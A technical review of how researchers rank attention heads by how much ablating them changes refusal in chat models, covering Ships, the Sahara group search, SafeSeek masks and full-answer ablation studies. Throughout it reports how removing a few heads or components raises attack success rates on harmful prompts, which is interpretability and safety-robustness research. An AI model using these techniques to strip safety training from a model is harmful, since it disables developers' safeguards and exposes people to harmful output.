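# Scoring individual attention heads by how much their ablation changes refusal

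## Attention heads, refusal and what a head score measures

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A model asked to help with a fraud, for example, typically answers with something like "I cannot help with that". Attention heads are small units inside the model that carry information from one part of the text to another, and a model may have a thousand or more of them. To find out which heads refusal depends on, researchers interfere with one head at a time, run the model again and record how much the refusal changes. They use these changes to score and rank the heads.

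A short list of heads gives researchers a place to start when explaining how a request leads to a refusal. The ranking also bears on how fragile safety training is, because if refusal depends on a handful of heads, anything that disturbs them may undo it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that much the same heads were critical in Llama-2 across 50 harmful prompts, and proposes dropping heads out during training so that safety depends on more of them. Some heads may also need weakening. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found heads in reasoning models that push against refusal. Ablating a small fraction of heads made poorly aligned models answer fewer than 10% of harmful prompts.

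### From the prompt to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. In a chat model, a fixed chat template surrounds the user's request with special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The distribution computed at the template's last token is therefore for the first token of the reply.

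Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself, and each layer adds to it twice. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions at layer $l$ and position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

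The attention term depends on all positions up to $i$, while the second term comes from the MLP block, a small network that works on position $i$ alone. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one raw score, or logit, for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$.

The attention term is itself a sum over heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the usual textbook formula is equivalent to running a layer's heads independently and letting each add its own output to the residual stream. For one head, that output at position $i$ is

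$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j.$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one over $j$ and determine how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and how it writes the copy. An experimenter can disable either the attention weights or the copying done by $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the two interventions may have different effects.

Only attention heads move information between token positions. Heads must therefore have brought any information about the user's request that the residual stream holds at the end of the template, where the reply begins. This is a good reason to look for refusal in them. Removing a head removes one term from the sum that makes up the residual stream. This changes the logits directly, and also indirectly by changing the input to every later layer.

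Llama-2-7b-chat, the model used in much of this research, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* that they modify about 0.006% of the model's parameters to ablate one head.

### Reading refusal from the reply

Checking the model's written answers is the obvious way to measure refusal, but it is slow when there are a thousand heads to test. Zhou and colleagues estimated that generating answers after ablating each head in turn would take about 850 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 6 hours for a score that needs no generated text.

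The low-compute alternative works because refusals tend to begin the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token, "Here", had a probability of only 0.26.

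Those openings also steer what follows. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They then compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

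$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. On harmful answers the divergence was largest over the first few tokens.

Arditi and colleagues use this regularity to measure refusal. For each model family, they pick the one or two tokens that usually open its refusals, add up their probabilities to get $P$, and take the log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$. A simpler measure is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for a refusing first token minus its logit for a complying one, such as "Sure". Some researchers pool several tokens on each side. For example, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares eight refusing tokens with eight complying ones and uses the same lists for every model.

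First-token measures are probably less reliable on newer models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training did, with much of the gain at positions 20 to 100 of the reply. A model trained that way might begin its reply agreeably and still refuse. With reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, a measurement can also come too early. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict refusal from internal vectors. In several poorly aligned models, its refusal score stayed high through the thinking, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, so a measurement taken during the thinking would have wrongly predicted a refusal.

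Using full answers avoids this problem, but the answers then have to be graded. The usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. (The name comes from work on attacks, but researchers also use it for plain requests to an altered model.) Researchers classify the replies using either a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or a second language model. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 replies. The phrase list agreed with the experts 56% of the time, and the two best judge models agreed about 90% of the time. The list's typical mistake was to count a reply as a success when the experts did not.

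Phrase lists are less reliable after ablation, because a damaged model can produce text that neither helps nor refuses. Gibberish contains no apology, so a phrase list counts it as compliance. A phrase list can also mistake confusion for refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, 46% of a Qwen model's replies were vague or non-committal with 200 heads ablated, often starting "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by", which a phrase list would count as a refusal. Judge models need rules for such cases. The rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count both evasive replies without substance and on-topic answers with nothing usable as refusals.

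### The prompts

Three sets of harmful prompts recur: AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on softening hard refusals, lists their sizes as 520, 100 and 100. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of AdvBench prompts are near-identical to at least one other. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A head score averaged over AdvBench therefore depends heavily on a few often-repeated requests, and agreement between two halves of the set is weak evidence that a ranking generalises. The sets also overlap, since JailbreakBench took 18 of its 100 prompts from AdvBench.

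Many experiments also need harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues drew theirs from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions ("Describe two benefits of going to college"). These prompts differ from AdvBench's in topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness, so a head that responds only to topic could look like a refusal head. JailbreakBench offers a tighter control because Chao and colleagues wrote a benign partner on the same subject for each harmful prompt. Some of those partners are borderline, though, and a cautious model may refuse them.

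Models refuse requests that are harmful, but also requests that are unclear or beyond their capabilities. Arditi and colleagues define a refusal direction as the difference between the mean residual-stream vectors on harmful and on harmless prompts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed such directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that they were distinct, with safety refusals grouped separately from refusals over capability or missing detail. A ranking of heads based on the harmful prompts in AdvBench might therefore not hold for other kinds of refusal.

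### The choices behind a score

Besides the prompts, an experimenter must choose what replaces the head's output. Zero ablation uses zeros or values very close to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, object that zero has no special meaning inside a model, and consider the head's average output over a dataset slightly more principled. They generally recommend activation patching, which inserts the same head's output from a different prompt, because it keeps the model closer to its normal range and isolates what differs between the two prompts. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of this swap without performing it. Uniform-attention ablation makes the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it still produces an output but can no longer pick out the important word.

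Scoring a head also requires choosing where in the text to intervene and where to read the result. Removing a head at every position captures its full effect, while a swap at one position shows where that effect occurs. No single position suits every model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found the internal safety signal far clearer at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the last token of generated text. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares activations with the refusal direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B, but at the fifth-from-last in Llama-3.1-8B.

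The remaining choice is which measure to use. Ships, the score that Zhou and colleagues introduced, is the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after ablation, while patching studies often use the logit difference. An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a model has only three possible first tokens. "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals, and "Sure" begins an answer.

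| | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | KL divergence from the intact model | Logit difference, "I" minus "Sure" | Logit difference, both refusing tokens pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Without head A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Without head B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Removing head A changes only the wording of the refusal, while removing head B makes the model comply half the time, yet the KL divergence ranks A well above B. The logit difference on a single pair of tokens gives the two heads nearly the same score. Pooling the refusing tokens correctly ranks B above A, but only if the experimenter knew in advance which tokens to pool.

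When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Components add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits are also roughly additive. Their effects on probabilities are not, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn that crude damage to the model can flatten its predictions and so shift the logit difference without affecting the mechanism under study. Attack success rate, by contrast, records only changes large enough to flip an answer, so a head that supplies a fifth of the push towards refusal may score zero.

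### Necessary and sufficient

A head is necessary for refusal if removing it stops the refusal, and sufficient if inserting its output from a harmful prompt makes the model refuse a harmless one. A head can have either property without the other.

A model might have two heads, C and D, that both detect harmful requests, and a later component that triggers refusal if either head signals. Removing only one head changes nothing, because the other still signals, but removing both stops refusal. One-at-a-time ablation therefore gives each head a score of zero, although together they account for all of the model's refusals. Inserting either head's output into a harmless run produces a refusal, so both heads get the highest score for sufficiency. If the later component instead requires both signals, removing either head stops refusal, and inserting either head's output alone does nothing. Heimersheim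 and Nanda describe the two arrangements as OR and AND gates and conclude that an experimenter needs to know which direction a test runs in before interpreting it.

In practice, redundancy is usually only partial. In self-repair, later components compensate for a removed one, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which this restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% would still show up in a logit difference, though perhaps not in the answers. In 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction stopped most refusals and that adding it caused refusals. Many heads can write along the same direction, so this result doesn't show whether any single head is necessary.

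### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same heads. It ranges from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical orders, with 0 for unrelated ones. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the top k heads in one ranking that are also in the top k of the other.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap can give different results for the same pair of rankings. In Llama-2-7b-chat, Zhou and colleagues found that ablating most heads singly made almost no difference to safety, so the order of the several hundred heads with scores near zero is likely to be mostly noise. That noise lowers the rank correlation even when both scores place the same few heads at the top. Top-k overlap is not affected by the order of those low-scoring heads, but it depends on the choice of k and doesn't reflect how far the first head's score is above the tenth's. It should also be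 compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads share about 0.1 heads on average, so even three or four shared heads is far more than chance would give.

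## Removing one head and measuring the change in the output distribution

Zhou and colleagues published the first of these scores, Ships, in October 2024 and presented it in a talk at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They start from a general definition that applies to any part of a model. Parameters matter for safety if ablating them makes refusal less likely, and the size of the change is

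$$\Delta p(\theta_C) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(R_\perp \mid x; \theta_O) \,\|\, p(R_\perp \mid x; \theta_O \setminus \theta_C)\big),$$

where $x$ is a harmful prompt, $R_\perp$ a refusing reply, $\theta_O$ the model's original parameters and $\theta_C$ the parameters under test. This is hard to compute directly, because a refusal can take countless forms and each has its own probability. For a single head $h$, Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution over the next token before and after ablation:

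$$\mathrm{Ships}(x, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x; \theta_O) \,\|\, p(x; \theta_O \setminus h)\big).$$

The prompt is still harmful, but the formula no longer includes refusal. The score reflects any change in the predicted token, whether or not it makes the model more willing to answer.

To score every head in Llama-2-7b-chat on one prompt, an experimenter runs the intact model once and then 1,024 more times, disabling a different head each time. Stopping each run at the first token of the reply saves compute, because full answers in these experiments run to 128 tokens.

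### Two ways to disable a head

A head's attention weights come from a score $z_j$ for each earlier token $j$. The score is the product of two vectors: a "query", which a matrix $W_Q$ computes from the current position, and a "key", which a matrix $W_K$ computes from token $j$. Softmax then turns the scores into weights. For uniform-attention ablation, Zhou and colleagues multiply $W_Q$ by a very small number $\epsilon$, which shrinks every score to $\epsilon z_j$. Since $e^{\epsilon z} \approx 1 + \epsilon z$ when $\epsilon$ is small, the weight on token $j$ out of $N$ becomes

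$$\frac{e^{\epsilon z_j}}{\sum_k e^{\epsilon z_k}} \approx \frac{1 + \epsilon z_j}{N + \epsilon \sum_k z_k} \to \frac{1}{N}.$$

Shrinking $W_K$ instead has the same effect, because the score is a product of the two.

Their other method multiplies $W_V$, the matrix that determines what the head copies, by $\epsilon$. The copying happens after the softmax, so the factor comes out of the sum and the head's output shrinks from $h$ to $\epsilon h$. When $\epsilon$ is close to zero, this is effectively zero ablation.

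Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and a head puts 0.91 of its attention on one alarming word and 0.01 on each of the other nine. The head's output then comes mostly from what the model has stored at that word. If the attention is made uniform, the word's share drops to 0.10, and later layers receive a blend in which the word barely stands out. If the values are scaled to zero instead, later layers receive nothing from this head.

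Uniform attention removes information from a head's output and replaces it with an even blend across positions, which the head may never have produced in training. If refusal then fails, the cause could be either the missing information or the unfamiliar input to later layers.

### What the ablations did to the answers

Zhou and colleagues tested Ships on Llama-2-7b-chat and on Vicuna-7b-v1.5, another chat model built on Llama-2-7b, with prompts from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench. For each prompt they scored every head, ablated the one with the highest score and generated an answer. When they ablated the head by making its attention uniform, the average attack success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. The abstract describes the Llama-2 result as a sixteenfold increase, but that multiple is large in large part because the starting rate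 was low. Vicuna's rate roughly doubled. The increases were 60 percentage points for Llama-2 and 28 for Vicuna.

In Llama-2, at least, removing just any head does not have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues also applied uniform attention to each of the 1,024 heads in turn and measured the attack success rate on JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. Ablating most heads made a negligible difference. The Ships scores are distributed similarly, with many small values and a long tail of a few high ones.

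In Llama-2, ablating the top-scoring head for each prompt by scaling its values raised the attack success rate by only 0.07 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.03 on JailbreakBench, compared with 0.66 and 0.62 for uniform attention. The gap was smaller in Vicuna, where scaling the values raised the rate by 0.15 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.09 on JailbreakBench, compared with 0.17 and 0.30 for uniform attention.

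Zhou and colleagues infer that these heads matter because they extract the harmful content of a request, which averaging over all tokens blurs. They suggest that value scaling has less visible effect because of redundancy, since the rest of the model can still produce a refusal without the head's contribution. They may be right, but that would mean the head's output isn't strictly necessary for refusal. If a model still refuses when the head's output is suppressed, but stops refusing when the head outputs an average over all tokens, the average itself might be causing the change. The two ablations also identify largely different heads in Llama-2, so comparing their results doesn't compare the same heads.

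Some of the effect of uniform attention comes after the first token, which Ships does not measure. When Zhou and colleagues made Llama-2's replies open with an agreeing phrase, the model often returned to refusing partway through, and the attack success rate was between 0.35 and 0.47 depending on the prompt set. With the same opening and uniform attention, the rate was between 0.68 and 0.76, so the ablation must also have weakened the model's tendency to return to refusing later in the reply.

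### One score for a whole set of prompts

Ships ranks heads separately for each prompt. To get one ranking for a whole dataset, Zhou and colleagues replace the output distribution with the model's internal vectors. They run every harmful prompt, collect the residual-stream vectors from the top layer and stack them into a matrix $M$ with one row per prompt. Singular value decomposition factors this matrix as $M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where the first few columns of $U$ describe the strongest patterns in how the activations vary across the prompts. They then repeat this with head $h$ ablated to get $U_h$, and add up the angles between the two sets of leading columns:

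$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{r} \phi_r, \qquad \phi_r = \cos^{-1} \sigma_r\big(U^{\top} U_h\big),$$

where $Q$ is the set of prompts and $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value of the product. The $\phi_r$ are called principal angles. They are all zero if ablation leaves the leading patterns where they were.

This version measures refusal even less directly than the original because it doesn't use any output tokens. It can also miss a change that affects all prompts equally. Suppose two prompts each have an activation that is a single number, equal to 3. The column of $U$ is then $(3, 3)$ scaled to length one. If ablating one head lowers the first activation to 1 and leaves the second at 3, the column turns by 27 degrees. If ablating another head lowers both activations to 1, the column doesn't turn and the head scores zero. Real activations have thousands of dimensions and the score uses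 several columns, so a head that changes the activations is unlikely to score exactly zero. But the score is still higher for uneven effects across prompts than for uniform ones, which seems backwards for finding heads that support refusal in general.

It still worked well in Llama-2-7b-chat, at least with uniform attention. The table gives the increase in attack success rate after ablating one, three or five heads. The first figure in each cell is for MaliciousInstruct and the second for JailbreakBench.

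| How Zhou and colleagues chose the heads | Ablation | One head | Three heads | Five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each prompt | Uniform attention | +0.66, +0.62 | +0.33, +0.39 | +0.56, +0.52 |
| Separately for each prompt | Values scaled to near zero | +0.07, +0.03 | +0.32, +0.41 | +0.28, +0.44 |
| Once for the whole dataset | Uniform attention | +0.63, +0.58 | +0.72, +0.68 | +0.66, +0.63 |
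| Once for the whole dataset | Values scaled to near zero | +0.01, −0.01 | +0.02, −0.01 | +0.03, 0.00 |

With uniform attention, ablating a single head fixed in advance for the whole dataset weakened refusal almost as much as ablating a head chosen for each prompt. This is probably the paper's strongest result, since it is hard to explain unless one head matters for most of the prompts. The per-prompt ranking looks less trustworthy below first place, because ablating more of its high-scoring heads made the attack success rate fall and then partly recover.

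The groups of heads in the lower half of the table come from Sahara (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm), a greedy search by Zhou and colleagues. It ablates the head with the highest dataset-level score, scores every remaining head again with that one still ablated, adds the highest-scoring one to the group, and repeats. Finding three heads this way takes about 3,000 evaluations, while Llama-2 has about 178 million possible groups of three. Zhou and colleagues also point out in their conference slides that a brute-force search would need full answers at every step.

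Ablating heads in groups of three raised the attack success rate the most. With larger groups, the model began to produce nonsense, which Zhou and colleagues count as a failed attack. Ablating three heads, about 0.018% of the parameters, gave an attack success rate of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for an earlier method that modified about 5% of the parameters. The paper describes this gain in precision as three orders of magnitude, although the ratio between the two percentages is closer to 280.

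A greedy search can miss heads that compensate for each other, like heads C and D in the earlier example, because neither may score highly enough on its own to be added to the group. The heads it finds also don't seem to be in the same part of every model. In Llama-2, the head with the largest effect is in one of the first few layers, but *ASGuard* (2025) re-ran Sahara with its default settings and found high-scoring heads in both early and late layers.

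### Whether these heads serve only refusal

A head could score highly on harmful prompts because the model needs it for every prompt. To check this, Zhou and colleagues ablated Llama-2's safety heads and tested the model on five standard benchmarks, including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC Challenge (school science questions). The scores fell only a little. When the ablation made the heads' attention uniform, the scores were typically higher than those of models compressed with two established pruning methods. But all five benchmarks ask the model to choose between a few given answers, so they might not reveal damage to longer writing.

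Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the heads existed before the model's safety training. They replaced the attention parameters of the Llama-2-7b chat model with those of the base model and changed nothing else. The hybrid refused harmful requests nearly as well as the chat model. Safety training must therefore have produced refusal mostly by changing other parameters, perhaps so that later components used information the heads were already extracting. The overlap in top heads between Llama-2 and Vicuna, which share a base model, fits this reading. If it is correct, "safety head" is a slightly misleading name for a head that detects sensitive content for several purposes.

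Scoring the heads on harmless prompts as well tests specificity more directly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, did this for vision-language models, which take both images and text. They used uniform attention and a simplified dataset-level score, the angle between the leading column of $U$ and that of $U_h$. They ranked heads once on 100 harmful examples that the model had refused and once on 100 ordinary questions about images, then dropped every head from the first list that also appeared near the top of the second.

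Ablating the five highest-ranked of the remaining heads made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer 59% of the harmful examples it had previously refused, and made MiniGPT-v2-7B answer 67%. Most of the top heads were in early layers. The subtraction is a sensible control that Ships lacks, but it is crude because it keeps heads that fall just below the cut-off on the harmless list and heads that respond to the harmful dataset's style rather than to harm. This score also uses only one column, so it is the version most likely to miss uniform effects.

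### What counted as a refusal

All of Zhou and colleagues' attack success rates depend on a phrase list. They count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of about 40 words or phrases. Many of these are the usual apologies, but the list also includes "However", "In fact", "responsible", "crime" and "important to note that", any of which a model could easily use while giving a harmful answer in full. "However" is presumably there to catch replies that begin to comply and then change course, but it also catches any answer that uses the word to introduce a drawback.

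A reply also counts as harmless if it repeats the same string several times or stops before 32 tokens. This catches most of the gibberish that ablation can produce. Together, the rules probably make the attack success rates too low more often than too high. The main exception would be fluent but off-topic text, which contains no listed phrase and isn't repetitive.

*SafeSteer* (2026) uses a list of 18 phrases that includes "illegal" and "unethical" but leaves out "However". The same ablated model could get quite different attack success rates under the two lists. *SafeSteer* also uses a judge model, which is instructed to count a lecture on ethics as a refusal only if the lecture contains no usable answer.

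Zhou and colleagues gave each request to the model either alone or in a plain template that labels it as a query and leaves a space for the answer. They avoided each model's own chat template so that results would be comparable across models and the scores would not reflect what the model had learned about the template during safety training. The drawback is that part of the refusal mechanism may depend on the chat template, since safety training used it. When they did use Llama-2's official template, with a one-line system prompt calling the model a helpful assistant, the intact model refused every request in all three prompt sets. Ablating the safety head with uniform attention raised the attack success rate to just over 0.3. The head therefore still matters in normal use, but its effect is only about half as large as the headline figure.

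Zhou and colleagues argue that system prompts, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, should not be used in this kind of measurement. They gave the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B a long safety instruction followed by three example exchanges. Although these models had no safety training, they refused almost everything, with an attack success rate of at most 0.05 on every prompt set. A model can therefore refuse just by following its prompt. If that prompt contains safety instructions, the top-ranked heads may be ones the model uses to follow instructions of any kind.

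This is a good reason to leave out system prompts when the aim is to find what safety training built in. It is less persuasive when the aim is to find what keeps a deployed model refusing, since many deployed models run with a system prompt. It also doesn't justify leaving out the chat template. The effects of safety training and the system prompt on refusal are also hard to separate. Given a detailed safety instruction and a harmful request, the ablated Llama-2 sometimes repeated part of the instruction instead of refusing or answering.

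### Changed wording and lost refusal

Head A in the earlier invented example got a high KL divergence for a change of wording alone. Splitting the formula shows how much of a score comes from wording and how much from refusal. Sort the possible first tokens into refusing and complying ones. Let $P$ be the total probability of the refusing tokens before ablation and $Q$ the total after it. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \underbrace{P \ln\frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-Q}}_{\text{change in refusal}} + \underbrace{P\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_R \,\|\, q_R) + (1-P)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_C \,\|\, q_C)}_{\text{change in wording}},$$

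where $p_R$ and $q_R$ are the distributions among refusing tokens only, and $p_C$ and $q_C$ those among complying tokens only. The table applies this to two invented heads, E and F, in a model with three possible first tokens. The divergences are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" | Total refusing | Ships | Part due to refusal | Part due to wording |
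|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | | | |
| Without head E | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Without head F | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Like head A, head E affects only the wording, yet it scores almost five times as high as head F. Removing head F makes the model comply 40% of the time. The "part due to refusal" is the score that Zhou and colleagues' general definition would give if refusing and complying were the only outcomes. On that measure, head F ranks first and head E scores zero.

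The KL divergence also doesn't show whether removing a head made refusal more or less likely. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.60, and removing some head raises this to 0.98. That head scores at least 0.90, about twice as much as head F, even though it was suppressing refusal. This matters little for Llama-2, which already refuses almost everything. It could matter for Vicuna, which answered 27% of the harmful prompts with all its heads in place, and for the reasoning models in which Yin and colleagues found heads that work against refusal.

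Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for using the whole distribution. Refusals to different harmful requests are very similar, and models have so many redundant parts that removing a single head usually changes almost nothing. They argue that if removing a head does move the distribution away from the standard refusal, the model is most likely moving towards an answer.

The claim about uniformity is well supported for intact models. Besides the Llama-2 figure of 96.1%, Qi and colleagues found that Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that each of several chat models has a handful of fixed refusal openings, which differ between developers. But the argument depends on refusals staying uniform after ablation, and the evidence for that is weaker. Zhou and colleagues extended their list of refusal phrases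 because the ablated models' style had changed and new phrases had become common. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* reports that a heavily ablated Qwen model gave vague apologies, so its wording had also changed even though it still didn't answer.

The results for Llama-2 also test the argument. With uniform attention it holds well, since ablating the highest-scoring head usually led to an answer. With value scaling it mostly fails, since removing the highest-scoring head, which by definition moves the distribution most, added only 0.07 and 0.03 to the attack success rate. It may be that no head moves the distribution very far when its values are scaled, so even the top score is small. Or some heads may move it far, but towards different refusals or broken text. In either case, the top of that ranking would be a poor guide to which heads refusal depends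 on. Splitting the scores into a refusal part and a wording part, as in the table above, would show which explanation is right.

A later paper quietly changes the formula. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, describe Ships as the average fall in the probability of refusal over a set $D$ of harmful prompts:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max\big(0,\; P(\text{refusal} \mid x) - P(\text{refusal} \mid x, h \text{ ablated})\big).$$

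Zhou co-wrote the paper, so this may be how the score's inventors now think of it, but the 2024 experiments used a different score. This version gives head E zero and head F 0.38, which is the right order. Unlike the original formula, it requires the experimenter to specify in advance what counts as a refusal.

Replacing negative values with zero can give a head a positive score even when its average effect is zero. If removing a head lowers the probability of refusal by 0.2 on half of the prompts and raises it by 0.2 on the other half, the head scores 0.1. Random variation around zero also produces a small positive score. Comparing published Ships values therefore requires knowing which formula was used to compute them.

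### Learning which components to remove

In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues find safety components without either formula, by attaching an on-off switch, or mask, to every component and learning all the settings together by gradient descent. They criticise head-by-head scoring and greedy search as slow, unstable and likely to pick out isolated parts of a mechanism. Because a switch that can only be on or off has no useful gradient, they run the model with the hard setting and compute the gradient as though the switch could move smoothly. For safety, they train two sets of masks at once. One must keep a small set of components that still refuses harmful requests, while the other must keep most of the model but remove its refusals. A penalty discourages overlap between the two. The method produces a set of components but doesn't rank them.

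The components can be attention heads, neurons or both. Yu and colleagues use "neuron" for a single output of any weight matrix, including those inside attention. They learned masks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 100 examples, then tested the model on prompts from the same source and on AgentHarm, a separate set of harmful tasks. Another language model judged the results. The last column of the table shows the change on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

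| Components removed | Attack success rate, same source | Attack success rate, AgentHarm | Change in MMLU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | −10.4 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | −5.5 |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | −5.5 |

Searching over heads alone gave the worst results on every measure. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 8.89% is 91 of them, and removing all 91 affected refusal no more than ablating a single head did in Llama-2. Differences between the models may explain part of this. But the masks remove a head by multiplying its output by zero, which had so little effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and a search based on uniform attention might have needed far fewer heads. The number of heads also depends on how strongly the training penalises large sets, so 91 isn't necessarily the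 minimum. The success of the neuron-only search doesn't prove that refusal is located in the MLP blocks, because that search could also select neurons inside attention.

Yu and colleagues also claim to have found a set of components sufficient for refusal. When they kept only 0.32% of Llama-3.1's heads and 1.38% of its neurons, the attack success rate was zero on both prompt sets. This is weak evidence, because a model stripped of nearly all its heads may be unable to write anything harmful, or anything coherent. Their experiment on removing implanted backdoors illustrates the problem. A version of the method without the hard on-off settings also reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to zero.

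## Ablating heads and reading the full answers

Unlike Ships, full answers show whether ablating a head has weakened refusal or only reworded it, and generating them for every head is practical on a small model. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) did this for all 336 heads of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers of 12 heads) and found that none was necessary for refusal.

### Every head of a small model

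Kwon zeroed one head's output throughout the reply, searched the finished text for a fixed list of refusal phrases, and repeated this for every head. The model refused every harmful prompt, both when intact and with any single head zeroed, so all 336 heads scored zero.

A bug could also produce 336 identical zeros. Kwon checked for one by removing all the attention from a middle layer, but refusal stayed at 100%, so the test was inconclusive. Comparing the logits showed that the ablation was working. Removing that layer's attention moved the vector of next-token logits by a distance of about 123, and removing a single head moved it by about 23.

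Spread evenly over Qwen2.5's vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, a distance of 23 would be only about 0.06 logits per token. This distance proves that the code ran, but it doesn't show how much any head contributed to the refusing tokens in particular. The score, like any measure based on finished answers, also misses a head whose contribution is too small to flip an answer by itself.

When Kwon removed the attention from the first layer, or from every layer, the refusal phrases disappeared completely, but the replies were gibberish ("silly silly noble glorious"). With all attention removed, the model produced the same string for every prompt. Scoring with a phrase list alone would have counted this as a total loss of refusal. Kwon therefore counts an ablation as removing refusal only if the model gives coherent harmful answers and its replies to harmless prompts don't deteriorate to a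 similar degree, a standard that no head or layer met.

The layer-level result was much the same in Phi-3-medium, a model with 14 billion parameters, 40 layers and heavier safety training. Kwon used 16 prompts that the intact model refused. Removing the first layer's attention cut refusal from 100% to 69% (11 of 16 prompts), but it also made the text more repetitive. No other layer caused a drop of 30 points or more. Sixteen prompts can't rule out smaller effects. If removing a layer's attention stopped 17% of refusals, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no change in 16 prompts. The test also didn't cover single heads, but a head is unlikely to be necessary if removing all the attention in its layer doesn't affect refusal, unless another head in that layer was offsetting its effect.

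### Removing heads in groups

Several heads can share a job that none of them is needed for individually, like heads C and D in the earlier example. There are far too many possible groups to test them all, so researchers rank the heads first and remove them from the top. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* ranks them by how strongly each one writes along the refusal direction $r$ at the last token:

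$$s_h^{(p)} = \frac{|O_h^{(p)} \cdot r|}{\|r\|},$$

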